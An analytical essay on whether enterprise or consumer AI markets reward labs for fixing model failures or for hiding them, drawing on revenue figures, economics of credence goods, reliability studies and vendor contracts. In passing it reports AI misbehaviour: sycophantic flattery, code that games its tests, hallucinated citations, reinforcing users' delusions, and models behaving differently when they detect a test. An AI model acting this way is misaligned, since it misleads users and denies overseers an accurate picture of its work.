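# Enterprise and consumer AI markets: which one rewards fixing failures, and which one rewards hiding them

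## What are the two markets, and what counts as fixing a failure?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop large language models, the systems behind the assistants ChatGPT and Claude, and sell closely related versions of them to organisations and to individuals. Both groups encounter failures, which here means any behaviour that a fully informed customer would count against the product, whether or not anyone notices it. For example, a model may present a false statement as fact (a hallucination), agree with a user who is wrong (sycophancy), or write code that passes its tests without doing the job. The lab can remove the cause, limit the damage, or make the failure harder to see. Some of the evidence conflicts with the common hypothesis that organisations pay for removing the cause because they need reliable tools, while individuals reward whatever keeps them coming back.

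### Who pays, who uses and who chooses

The enterprise market consists of organisations that buy AI under a commercial agreement. Some buy seats, which are staff accounts in the lab's own app. Others buy access to an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model, or buy another vendor's product with the model inside it. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to* that Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, made the same distinction between ChatGPT for teams and APIs for developers. Often, managers choose and pay for the AI that employees use. When a shop puts a model into its customer service, the users are members of the public who had no say in the choice.

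In the consumer market, individuals use an assistant under standard terms, whether free, with advertising or through a personal subscription. Users choose the assistant themselves, but most do not pay. OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of weekly active users, according to press accounts in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, more than nine in ten of whom pay nothing. OpenAI can earn money from these users if they later subscribe or see the advertising it introduced this year, and both depend on their coming back.

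OpenAI therefore counts weekly users and the share who pay, while Anthropic's IPO prospectus counts large accounts. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The prospectus also reports net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year ago. Anthropic's figure is about 900%, so customers who spent $100 then would spend roughly $900 now, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) explains. None of these numbers measures failures. Spending can rise ninefold because the model improved, because more staff use it, or because automated agents consume more text per task. Customers who pay by use also normally pay for failed attempts.

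Customer size distinguishes the two markets more firmly than contracts do. Investors often contrast the markets by what keeps customers from leaving. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, sets Anthropic apart from consumer-weighted businesses "where retention is behavioral rather than contractual". The prospectus weakens that contrast because, as Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, many Anthropic customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts that revenue at $33.24 billion, so the five spent about $8.3 billion. Any one of them can make a failure expensive for Anthropic by leaving, which no single subscriber can do.

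Some customers straddle the line, and the agreement they use the model under is the best guide to where they belong:

- A lone developer who buys API access accepts commercial terms and pays by use, which puts that developer nearest the enterprise market, but with a consumer's bargaining power.
- An employee who does office work in a personal account is a consumer, although the employer bears the cost of a wrong answer and may hold no record of the conversation. This is unlikely to be rare: more than 60% of American AI users say they use the tools for work, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.
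- A firm that builds a consumer app on a lab's API is an enterprise customer, but if the app lives on return visits, the firm will want a model that produces them.

Consumer taste also directly affects what businesses buy. VentureBeat, a technology publication, notes that IT departments meet less resistance to ChatGPT when employees already use it at home.

### How the revenue divides

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told shareholders on 14 August that the business was about 60% consumer and 40% enterprise at the start of 2026, and that most revenue now came from enterprise customers. Her statement comes from IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the same claim at a conference on 4 November, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales from* (2026). Mint's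 *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, dates the crossover to the third quarter. The reports don't give the current percentage.

They also disagree about the starting point. Perez (2026), in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*, writes that enterprise previously made up only around 30% of revenue, against Friar's 40%. The 30% is probably from an earlier date. Brockman said that annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a year) grew 70% in the third quarter and that the enterprise business doubled. At those rates, enterprise would end above half of revenue only if it began above 42.5%.

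Anthropic leans much further towards business, but its prospectus divides revenue by how customers pay, not by whether they are businesses. Financial Express quotes the filing as saying that consumption-based revenue, which customers pay according to use, will remain "the substantial majority" of the total. The rest includes personal subscriptions such as Pro and Max, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. The company's running estimate of its annual revenue uses the same division. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters columnist's unnamed source, who says that Anthropic multiplies 28 days of consumption sales by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12. Consumption revenue therefore includes a hobbyist's API bill, and subscription revenue would include a company's flat-rate seats.

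The only figures that split Anthropic's revenue by type of customer come from analysts. PitchBook put enterprise at 80% of that revenue in June, and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* also said roughly 80%. I would be wary of the precision of these figures.

The same PitchBook note estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%, a few months before the company reported about 900%. The broad picture still fits outside estimates of Claude's consumer reach. MediaPost cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT.

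The two companies' revenue totals are harder to compare than their shares. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected OpenAI's figure to $50 billion in October. Investors had calculated $70 billion by applying Anthropic's method to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (Business Today, 2026).

### One model, several versions

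A lab first trains a base model on a large amount of text. It then tunes the model using a reward signal (a score for each response), which makes some kinds of answer more likely and others less. The lab can repeat the tuning from the same base model and release the results as separate versions. A chat app adds instructions that the user does not see, along with memory, search and filters. A business that uses the API writes its own instructions and can add its own filters.

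Which users see a failure depends on where it originates. A gap in the base model's knowledge tends to show up in every product built on that model. But if a failure comes from tuning the chat version or from the app's instructions, both the failure and its fix may be limited to the app.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and reversed the update within days after users complained that the model had become excessively flattering, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI's developer documentation listed dated snapshots of GPT-4o, which stayed fixed, and a separate model name, chatgpt-4o-latest, which followed the version in ChatGPT. A company whose software used the August 2024 snapshot got neither the April update nor its reversal. VentureBeat reports that enterprise customers found the episode disruptive, but it names none, and the claim can apply only to firms whose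 staff worked in ChatGPT or whose software used chatgpt-4o-latest.

More than half of Anthropic's customers spending more than $100,000 used both its developer platform and at least one of its own apps in the third quarter of 2026, up from around 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express. When Anthropic fixes a failure in an app, these customers can't assume that the model behind their own software has changed.

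### Repair, containment and concealment

Suppose a retailer's assistant answers 10,000 refund questions a month. Sale items carry a 14-day refund limit, but in 500 conversations the assistant promises 30 days, and 25 customers complain.

A repair makes the failure rarer, including in cases nobody checks. The retailer finds that the assistant has been reading an outdated policy page, replaces the page, and trains the assistant to admit when it cannot find a rule. Containment limits the failure's reach or damage but leaves its cause in place. The retailer has staff approve every refund answer on large orders, which make up a fifth of the total. Concealment makes the failure less visible without making it rarer. The retailer might drop the link to the written policy from each answer, so fewer customers discover the mistake. This is concealment even if the designer only wanted a tidier screen,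 because the definition depends on the effect.

With invented but plausible numbers, the month after each change looks like this:

| Change | Wrong answers written | Wrong answers received | Complaints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 500 | 500 | 25 |
| Repair | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Containment | 500 | 400 | 20 |
| Concealment | 500 | 500 | 5 |

A manager who sees only the complaints cannot tell whether the failure was fixed or hidden. To find out, someone has to check whether the failure also became rarer in conversations that no reviewer or customer had flagged, by drawing a random sample of them and comparing each answer with the written policy. Rerunning the 25 complaints would not be enough, because the retailer could have scripted correct answers to those questions.

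Containment doesn't count as a fix under this test, but it may still be the right choice. From the first day, staff approval protects the customers with the most at stake, while finding the cause could take weeks. But with fewer complaints, there is also less pressure to find it.

### The main positions

VentureBeat argues that enterprise demand rewards safety. It cites estimates from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models in late 2025 and OpenAI had 27%, and it attributes Anthropic's lead to Claude's predictability. Its best evidence comes from Gunjan Patel, a director of engineering at Palo Alto Networks, a security company that gave Claude to 2,500 developers. Patel said that Anthropic "prioritized safety and security a lot more than other LLMs". Brockman now describes OpenAI's task in similar terms, as building trust and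 proving a reliable partner, though he did so in a sales pitch.

Later events make the causal claim look too strong. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, analysed spending on the two labs by some 120,000 companies. Anthropic took three-quarters of it at the start of 2026. By September, Mint reports, the split was roughly even, which Brockman credits to new coding tools and a new model. Buyers who had chosen Anthropic mainly for its safety should have been slower to move. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" against less constrained rivals. It also reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the last quarter's revenue, which suggests that customers strongly prefer the newest models. Some of them may want reliability as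 well, but we can't tell from these figures how much they pay for it.

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argues that consumer incentives work against accuracy because users would abandon an assistant that often answered "I don't know."

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues doubt that buyers in either market can tell good products from bad (*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, 2026). They borrow the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". When buyers cannot distinguish a careful product from an imitation with the same marketing, they discount every seller's claims. The careful firm then cannot charge enough to recover the cost of its care, so it has less reason to be careful. Publishing known weaknesses does not solve the problem, they argue, because it gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a list of the firm's faults, while a rival that stays silent avoids that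 exposure.

VentureBeat, by contrast, says Anthropic's 153-page safety document for one model allows conversations with corporate purchasers that a rival's 60 pages cannot. Papakonstantinou and colleagues have little direct evidence about such purchasers because they surveyed 56 venture-capital practitioners. Of these, 73% expected stronger responsible-AI practices to bring financial success, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Unlike investors, procurement departments can test a model on their own work before they sign a contract. If those trials expose the failures that matter, business demand can pay for fixing them. Otherwise, a lab can win the contract by hiding failures, just as it could win a consumer's return visit.

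## Who notices when the AI is wrong?

A trial before purchase reveals only the failures that someone can recognise. A programmer notices within seconds when code crashes, but a patient who follows mediocre medical advice and recovers anyway may never learn that the advice was poor. Economists classify products by when, if ever, buyers can judge their quality, and the same classification works for AI failures.

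### Goods that buyers can and cannot judge

Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before they pay, and an experience good, such as wine, once they have used it. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives these examples and credits the classification to the economist Phillip Nelson's 1970 work. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge reliably even after using it. After a car repair, for example, the driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new gearbox. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) note in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that this worry remains after the car is repaired and the bill is paid.

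Most AI products mix the three. The price of a subscription is a search quality, which an advertisement can convey directly, as Nelson argued in *Advertising as Information*. Speed and tone become clear with use. Whether the answers are right depends on the task, and even within one task some failures are much easier to see than others:

| Task | What the user can check at once | What may come out later | What may never come out |
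|---|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Whether the tests pass | Bugs that appear in use | A security hole that nobody finds |
| Customer support | Whether the reply is quick and clear | A refund that the shop then refuses | Customers who accept a wrong answer and leave |
| Legal research | Whether a cited case exists | An objection from the other side | A relevant case that the search missed |
| Medical advice | Whether the advice is clear | Symptoms that get worse | Whether the patient recovered because of the advice |
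| Emotional support | Whether the user feels better | Trouble with sleep, work or friends | How the user would have fared without it |

Code with tests is closest to a search good because the programmer can run the tests before accepting the work. This holds only if the tests check for what the programmer wants. A model that passes them without doing the job (test gaming) hides a failure that would otherwise be easy to see.

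Emotional support is the hardest case because agreement can feel like help while it makes a bad situation worse, so the user's reaction to an answer may be misleading. In the other four tasks, a user who is unhappy with the answer has usually found a real fault, even if many faults go unnoticed.

How easy an answer is to check also depends on who is asking. A doctor can judge a suggested dose that a patient has to take on trust. Businesses have an advantage over consumers when the doctors, lawyers and programmers they employ read the output. A small firm that buys legal AI because it has no lawyer has to trust the output, as the patient does.

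### What happens to the price of reliability

In Akerlof's market for lemons, buyers' doubts can drive the reliable products out altogether. Suppose that a reliable assistant is worth $100 a month to a business and costs $80 to supply. An unreliable one is worth $40 and costs $30. If buyers could tell them apart, both would sell at a profit. But if they cannot, and half the assistants on offer are reliable, a buyer will pay at most the average value:

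0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $40 = $70

The reliable vendor loses money at that price, so it leaves the market or stops spending on reliability. Once buyers realise that only unreliable assistants remain, they offer no more than $40. In general, if a share *q* of the assistants is reliable, buyers will pay up to 40 + 60*q* dollars, so reliable vendors can cover their costs only if *q* is at least two-thirds. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that a market can lose its good products even when buyers would have paid for them.

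*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which makes the case for independent audits of AI labs, predicts this outcome for claims about safety.

AI vendors depend on customers who come back every month, and they can lose those who notice failures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews economic models in which a firm's reputation makes up for what buyers cannot see and pushes the firm to take more care. The effect weakens with more competitors or more similar products. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects competition to reward labs for reducing frequent, visible errors such as hallucinations, since unreliability keeps customers from using AI for important work. He doesn't expect it to reward them for preventing rare disasters.

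But a reputation can only reflect failures that someone noticed, so lemons pricing is a better prediction for particular failures than for whole companies. The same lab can work hard on failures that customers notice, such as crashes and invented citations, and neglect those they don't notice, such as a missed case or harmful reassurance.

### What an average score leaves out

Buyers often compare models by average accuracy, the share of test tasks that each completes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure aspects of reliability that this average doesn't capture. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps with tools such as a browser or a database. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research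 and file-handling tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys, that the benchmark's builders had missed.

The twelve metrics fall into four groups:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. The researchers ran each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)². Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because this measures repeatability rather than success.
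- Robustness is whether the agent copes with changed conditions. The researchers reworded each instruction five ways, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They then divided accuracy under each change by normal accuracy, with a maximum score of 1.
- Predictability is whether the agent's confidence tells the user when to check its work. Tasks on which it reports 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time (calibration). It should also be more confident about its successes than its failures (discrimination).
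- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm that could do. The score is 1 minus the rate of violations times their average severity. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.98.

An AI system with a safety score as high as 0.98 could still make a few disastrous errors, so Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score and reported it separately.

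Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability across 24 months of model releases, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated and broke fewer rules. But consistency remained low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in customer service. The study used only two benchmarks and one agent design for each, and a language model judged the safety violations, so the results may not apply to a particular company's system.

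A consumer who gets one answer to one question learns almost nothing about how reliable the AI is. If asking again produces a different answer, the consumer knows that at least one of the two is suspect, but not which. A business can rerun a few hundred of its own tasks, reword them and see how often the result changes. To measure calibration, it also needs the right answers, which usually means paying experts to work them out.

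Serious errors are the hardest to observe because they are rare. If an agent makes one in every 1,000 tasks, someone who uses it 100 times has about a 10% chance of encountering one. If a business checks 200 random outputs, there is an 18% chance that the sample includes one. It would have to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

The cost of a task is also uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues found that the same task could use very different amounts of text and computing from run to run, especially on the GAIA benchmark. A business that pays by use can read the bill but can't easily tell how much of the work was necessary.

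Users know that failures are common. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI. But users can't tell from this general suspicion which of today's answers is wrong.

### How a failure reaches the lab

In the enterprise market, an employee or a customer has to recognise the failure and tell the team that runs the system. The team then has to find the record, reproduce the error and work out its cause. If the model is at fault, the team has to tell the lab, often through another software vendor, and send enough of the conversation for an engineer to investigate. The report can stop at any of these steps. Only 25 of the 500 customers whom the retailer's assistant misled about refunds complained. The assistant had been reading an outdated policy page, so a report to the lab would have achieved little.

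Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Assurance* why businesses often miss failures at first. Conventional monitoring detects crashes and error codes, but a hallucinated answer arrives on time and in good prose, so the software records it as a success. Many business systems also search company documents and pass the results to the model. A wrong answer can come from fetching the wrong document or misreading the right one, and even a correct answer doesn't prove that the search worked.

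Badagi and colleagues recommend that a business keep a test set, a collection of questions with agreed standards for a good answer. They recommend rerunning it whenever the business changes its instructions or its model, and regularly in between, because a provider may update the model without warning. Dated snapshots like those OpenAI offered for GPT-4o reduce that risk, though providers eventually withdraw old models. Badagi and colleagues work for Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy that has an interest in businesses taking the problem seriously. Their technical explanation is convincing, but it doesn't establish how many companies keep test sets.

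A trial before the contract can't replace continued checking. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a trial captures a single moment, while the system and the way people use it keep changing. Advanced models are also increasingly able to detect a test and behave differently during it.

Data terms limit how far the lab can look for business failures itself. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly similar rules:

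| Type of account | May the lab train on conversations? | How long does the lab normally keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | If the user's settings allow it | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion |
| ChatGPT business plans and Claude for Work | No, by default | Depends on the plan and the customer's settings |
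| OpenAI and Anthropic APIs | No, by default | Usually no more than 30 days |

Some API customers could also arrange for the lab to keep almost nothing. The labs could keep more to meet legal demands or when safety filters had flagged a conversation. Both labs revise these terms, and a large customer may negotiate its own, so a buyer's current contract is a better guide than this general pattern.

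Businesses have good reason to ask for such terms, because their conversations may contain trade secrets or patients' records, but the terms leave the lab with less evidence. Suppose a hospital notices in March that its assistant has been mixing up two drugs since January. If the lab deletes API records after 30 days, its engineers can study the January errors only through whatever logs the hospital kept and is willing to share.

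A lab can learn of a consumer failure more directly than an enterprise one, because it may already hold the conversation and the user can flag an answer with one click. But a thumbs-down shows only that the user disliked the answer, and a user who believes a false answer has no reason to give one. The lab can also search stored conversations for failures that nobody reported, but it has to decide what to look for. OpenAI, for example, held conversations with distressed users for a long time without searching them for signs of distress.

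Outside reporting channels do little to fill these gaps. Papakonstantinou and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where operators must report incidents, and with medicine, where regulators collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. The United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures in general. The European Union has begun to introduce reporting duties for some systems, but enforcement is less mature than in aviation and medicine.

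### Are consumer products easier to judge?

Businesses have expert staff, test sets and logs, which suggests that they notice more errors than consumers do. Trout argues nearly the opposite. He writes that the everyday safety and reliability of consumer products "appear fairly transparent", because anyone can look up hallucination benchmarks and reviewers document how well each model writes code. He says a business may deploy a system so extensively that the consequences are far-reaching and hard to foresee. He cites commentators who blame this on the complexity of AI systems, the secrecy about their training data and how quickly they change.

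Trout compares two different things: how accurate the product is for consumers, and what happens to businesses after they build it into their work. A bank can read the same benchmarks as a student and also test the product on its own documents. The student, meanwhile, can't easily foresee how three years of relying on an assistant will affect her education.

Public benchmarks are also too weak as evidence to support his argument. They mostly report averages, which leave out the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured. Badagi and colleagues add that a model with a top coding score may still repeatedly break a financial company's formatting rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" when it examined what developers disclose about their models. That undermines the claim of transparency for both kinds of customer.

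Trout himself allows two exceptions for consumers. Most users probably don't know how companies collect and use their data, and in a growing number of cases an assistant has slowly reinforced a user's delusions. Both are credence failures. His claim therefore holds for errors that users and reviewers can recognise, such as broken code, but not for those where consumers most need help judging the product.

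Trout's point about businesses is stronger. An assistant that misreads one clause of an insurance policy may repeat the mistake across thousands of claims, and other software may act on the results before anyone looks at them. Several insurers now sell cover for AI errors, which suggests that some business customers don't trust their ability to judge the risk. Trout works for one of those insurers, which benefits if more businesses feel this way, although he says it did not fund the article.

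### When the paying client misses the error

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for A$440,000. It reviewed the government's system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a fellow academic with a book he had never heard of. He found up to 20 errors, including references to research that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

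Deloitte corrected the report, and the department published the new version in October. In it, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, a fact missing from the original. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Deloitte accepted that some references were wrong and did not publicly blame the AI, though invented books and quotations are typical hallucinations.

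A false reference is among the easiest AI failures to check, since anyone can search for the book. Yet Deloitte's review missed one, and so did the department. The department had hired outside experts so that it wouldn't have to do the work itself, and nothing in the report indicated that there was AI output to check. So although its contract, budget and staff gave it the means to find the error, it had no particular reason to look.

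Rudge could find the error because the department had put the report on its website and he knew the field. Most consulting reports stay inside the client's organisation, where no outside specialist will read them. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent published work, and we can't tell from a single case how often paying clients miss such errors.

When a company buys AI for its own staff, the manager who signs the contract sees how many employees use the tool, what it costs and perhaps how quickly they finish their work. Many employees correct the AI's wrong answers and move on, so the mistakes don't show up in the manager's figures. If 200 employees each spend 20 minutes a day on these corrections, the company loses about 67 hours of work a day.

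Some employees also have reasons to keep quiet. They may like the tool and fear losing it, or they may have relied on an answer they should have checked. Managers have mixed incentives to record failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the standard of care for using AI is still unsettled, so a court may later find a company negligent for a decision that seemed reasonable at the time. Good records could help the company show that it took care, but they could also show that it knew about a failure and did nothing.

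Employees who check the AI's output help contain its errors. Rabanser and colleagues credit such checking for the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. But it also allows a manager to renew the contract for years without learning how often the model is wrong. If the company later automates the task and removes the reviewers, customers start to receive the errors that employees used to catch.

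## What do business contracts make the vendor pay for?

Under the largest suppliers' standard terms, the lab pays for some outages and some copyright claims, but almost never for a wrong answer. If the lab had to cover the money that AI errors cost businesses and their customers, it would have a financial reason to fix the cause of those errors.

### What the standard terms promise

Three kinds of clause determine most of what a vendor owes. A service-level agreement (SLA) sets a target for measured performance, such as uptime, and a remedy if the vendor misses it. An indemnity requires one party to cover specified losses or legal claims that the other faces. A liability cap limits the total amount one party can owe the other.

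| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft, for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 99.9% for enterprises that prepay for capacity | Best effort on the standard API tier | 99.9%, with a credit of 10% of the month's charge below that |
| Correct output | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Intellectual-property claims | Covers claims over the service and its outputs, with exclusions | Covers claims over paid use and outputs, with exclusions | Covers claims over outputs if the customer keeps required safeguards on |
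| Customer data | No training unless the customer agrees | No training | No training of foundation models without permission |
| Notice of model changes | Six months before most models retire, three for variants, as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days before a model retires | Retirement date set 18 months after launch |
| Total liability | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | 12 months' fees, with exceptions |

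The Microsoft entries on accuracy, copyright, data and liability follow its standard terms as of 2025. At all three companies, large customers often negotiate their own terms, which rarely become public.

None of the three contracts guarantees correct output. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers take the model "as is", with no warranty that its outputs are accurate or complete. They must decide where a person should review the outputs and warn their own users to check factual claims before relying on them. OpenAI's current agreement, which took effect in January 2026, disclaims any guarantee that content will be accurate or "that defects will be corrected" (ConductAtlas, *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements*, 2026). OpenAI's May 2025 agreement did warrant that the service would match its documentation, but documentation describes features and doesn't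 promise that a particular answer will be right.

Uptime is easier to promise because both sides can measure it. A 99.9% target allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Redress Compliance (2026), a consultancy that negotiates software contracts, notes that Microsoft's uptime SLA only measures whether the service answered. If a business pays $10,000 a month and the service is down for four hours, availability falls to 99.4% and the business gets a $1,000 credit. If the service stays up all month but gets a tenth of its answers wrong, the business gets no credit.

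A vendor can keep a measurable promise about speed even when many requests are slow. Under OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, enterprises that prepay for GPT-5.5 should get more than 50 tokens (word fragments) a second 99% of the time. OpenAI measures the median request in each five-minute period, so almost half the requests could be slower without breaking the promise. In *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer complained that OpenAI described its method too vaguely for anyone to reproduce. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, the company's premium high-speed service has no speed guarantee for the newer GPT-6 Astra, while some enterprise agreements give credits for missed targets on older models.

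Anthropic's *Service tiers* offers only best-effort availability on the standard tier. The Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the availability of Claude's API at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. A 99.9% target would have allowed about two hours.

Copyright is the one area where all three companies accept some liability for what a model writes. They added this cover in late 2023 and early 2024, when buyers worried that authors and artists would sue them. A copyright claim involves an identifiable work and an owner who has to prove the case, so it is easier to define and price than a wrong answer. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer that disabled or ignored OpenAI's filters loses the cover, which gives customers a reason to keep the filters on.

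Customers also have limited protection when a model changes. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises 60 days' notice before a public model retires. An earlier version of the page, *Model Deprecations*, generally promised six months. OpenAI still promises six months for most models unless safety or compliance requires less. But on 14 October 2026 it announced, without giving a reason, that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots three months later, on 14 January. Microsoft sets retirement dates much further ahead but can retire a model early over security or compliance problems.

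If a claim succeeds, the cap limits how much the business can recover. A business that spends $120,000 a year on a model and loses $2 million in sales because of a bad answer could normally recover at most $120,000. It would probably recover nothing, because OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude lost profits and neither promises that answers will be right.

### One wrong answer along the supply chain

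Suppose the retailer from the earlier example bought its assistant from a software vendor, which built it on a lab's API. A customer buys a $300 coat in the sale. The assistant tells her she has 30 days to return it, although the limit is 14. When she tries to return it on day 20, the retailer refuses.

A customer who gives up bears the loss. The best-known precedent for suing is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

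Air Canada refused the claim and argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

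The decision doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot probably wasn't a modern language model. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, so the retailer would still have trouble blaming its assistant. A prominent warning to check every answer might help the retailer, although linking to the correct policy didn't help Air Canada. Consumer law can also limit such warnings, as a later section explains.

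The retailer would then want the vendor to reimburse the $300. An October 2026 legal analysis published by Mondaq explains why vendors of AI agents resist. They buy access to a lab's model on standard terms they have little power to change. They can't see what the lab trained it on, and they often learn of changes when everyone else does. If they guaranteed the model's behaviour, they could owe their customers money that they couldn't recover from the lab.

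According to the analysis, this is a reason to negotiate but doesn't justify a blanket disclaimer. Vendors have traditionally been responsible for the subcontractors they choose. When software moved to the cloud, some vendors argued that an outage at their cloud provider was like a power cut and should not count against them. Buyers pushed back, and vendors eventually handled the risk through backup systems, recovery plans, insurance and higher prices.

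The same solution works less well for AI. A cloud failure mostly affects whether the software is available and secure, while a model also determines what the software does. For example, an agent might read a complaint, choose a response and issue a credit. If the lab retunes the model, the agent stays online but may start making different decisions, which a second data centre can't prevent.

A buyer can still get narrower promises. The vendor might agree that the agent will follow a set workflow, stay within spending limits and hand certain cases to a person. The parties can also agree on how often the agent should reach the right outcome, and agree to retest it when the model changes. If the agent falls short, the buyer could reduce its authority, end the contract or get a refund.

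The retailer's chance of recovering the $300 depends on what went wrong. If the contract barred the agent from promising refunds above $200, the vendor broke a rule it had agreed to enforce. If the agent stayed within its limits but misread the returns policy, the retailer probably bears the loss, unless such errors were frequent enough to miss an agreed accuracy target. Most of these promises concern limits and approvals, so they give the vendor a stronger reason to contain failures than to make them rarer, though the accuracy target does reward making them rarer.

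A vendor that does pay will find it very hard to recover anything from the lab, which never promised a correct answer. The vendor may even owe the lab money. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allowed it to require customers to cover third-party claims related to the applications they build. Anthropic has a narrower requirement, under which customers must cover claims related to the data they supply or to use that breaks its policies.

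Some vendors pass the lab's terms on to their own customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* identifies three software agreements that bind the vendor's customers to Anthropic's terms and repeat its accuracy warning almost word for word. Three contracts are too few to show how common this is, but a vendor can use such terms to avoid promising its customers more than the lab promised it.

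Whoever ends up paying for the coat, the lab keeps the fee for the answer that caused the dispute.

### What an audit trail can prove

Moffatt could show the tribunal a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Without it, the tribunal might have had to choose between Moffatt's memory and the company's denial. A business needs more than a screenshot because it also has to establish why the answer was wrong.

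An audit trail is a record of inputs, outputs and actions from which someone can reconstruct a failure later. For the coat, it would contain the customer's question, the policy page that the assistant retrieved, the vendor's instructions, the model version, the answer and any human approval. The retailer could then tell several explanations apart:

- If the assistant retrieved an outdated policy page, the fault probably lies with the retailer, which should have replaced it.
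- If the vendor's instructions told the assistant to offer 30 days on everything, the vendor made the mistake.
- If the assistant had the right page and clear instructions but misread them, the model failed, and the lab's disclaimer probably protects it.
- If the errors began on the day the vendor changed models, the retailer can ask whether the vendor gave the notice and ran the tests that it had promised.

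The last case requires records from before and after the change. It also shows why a log is much less useful without the model version.

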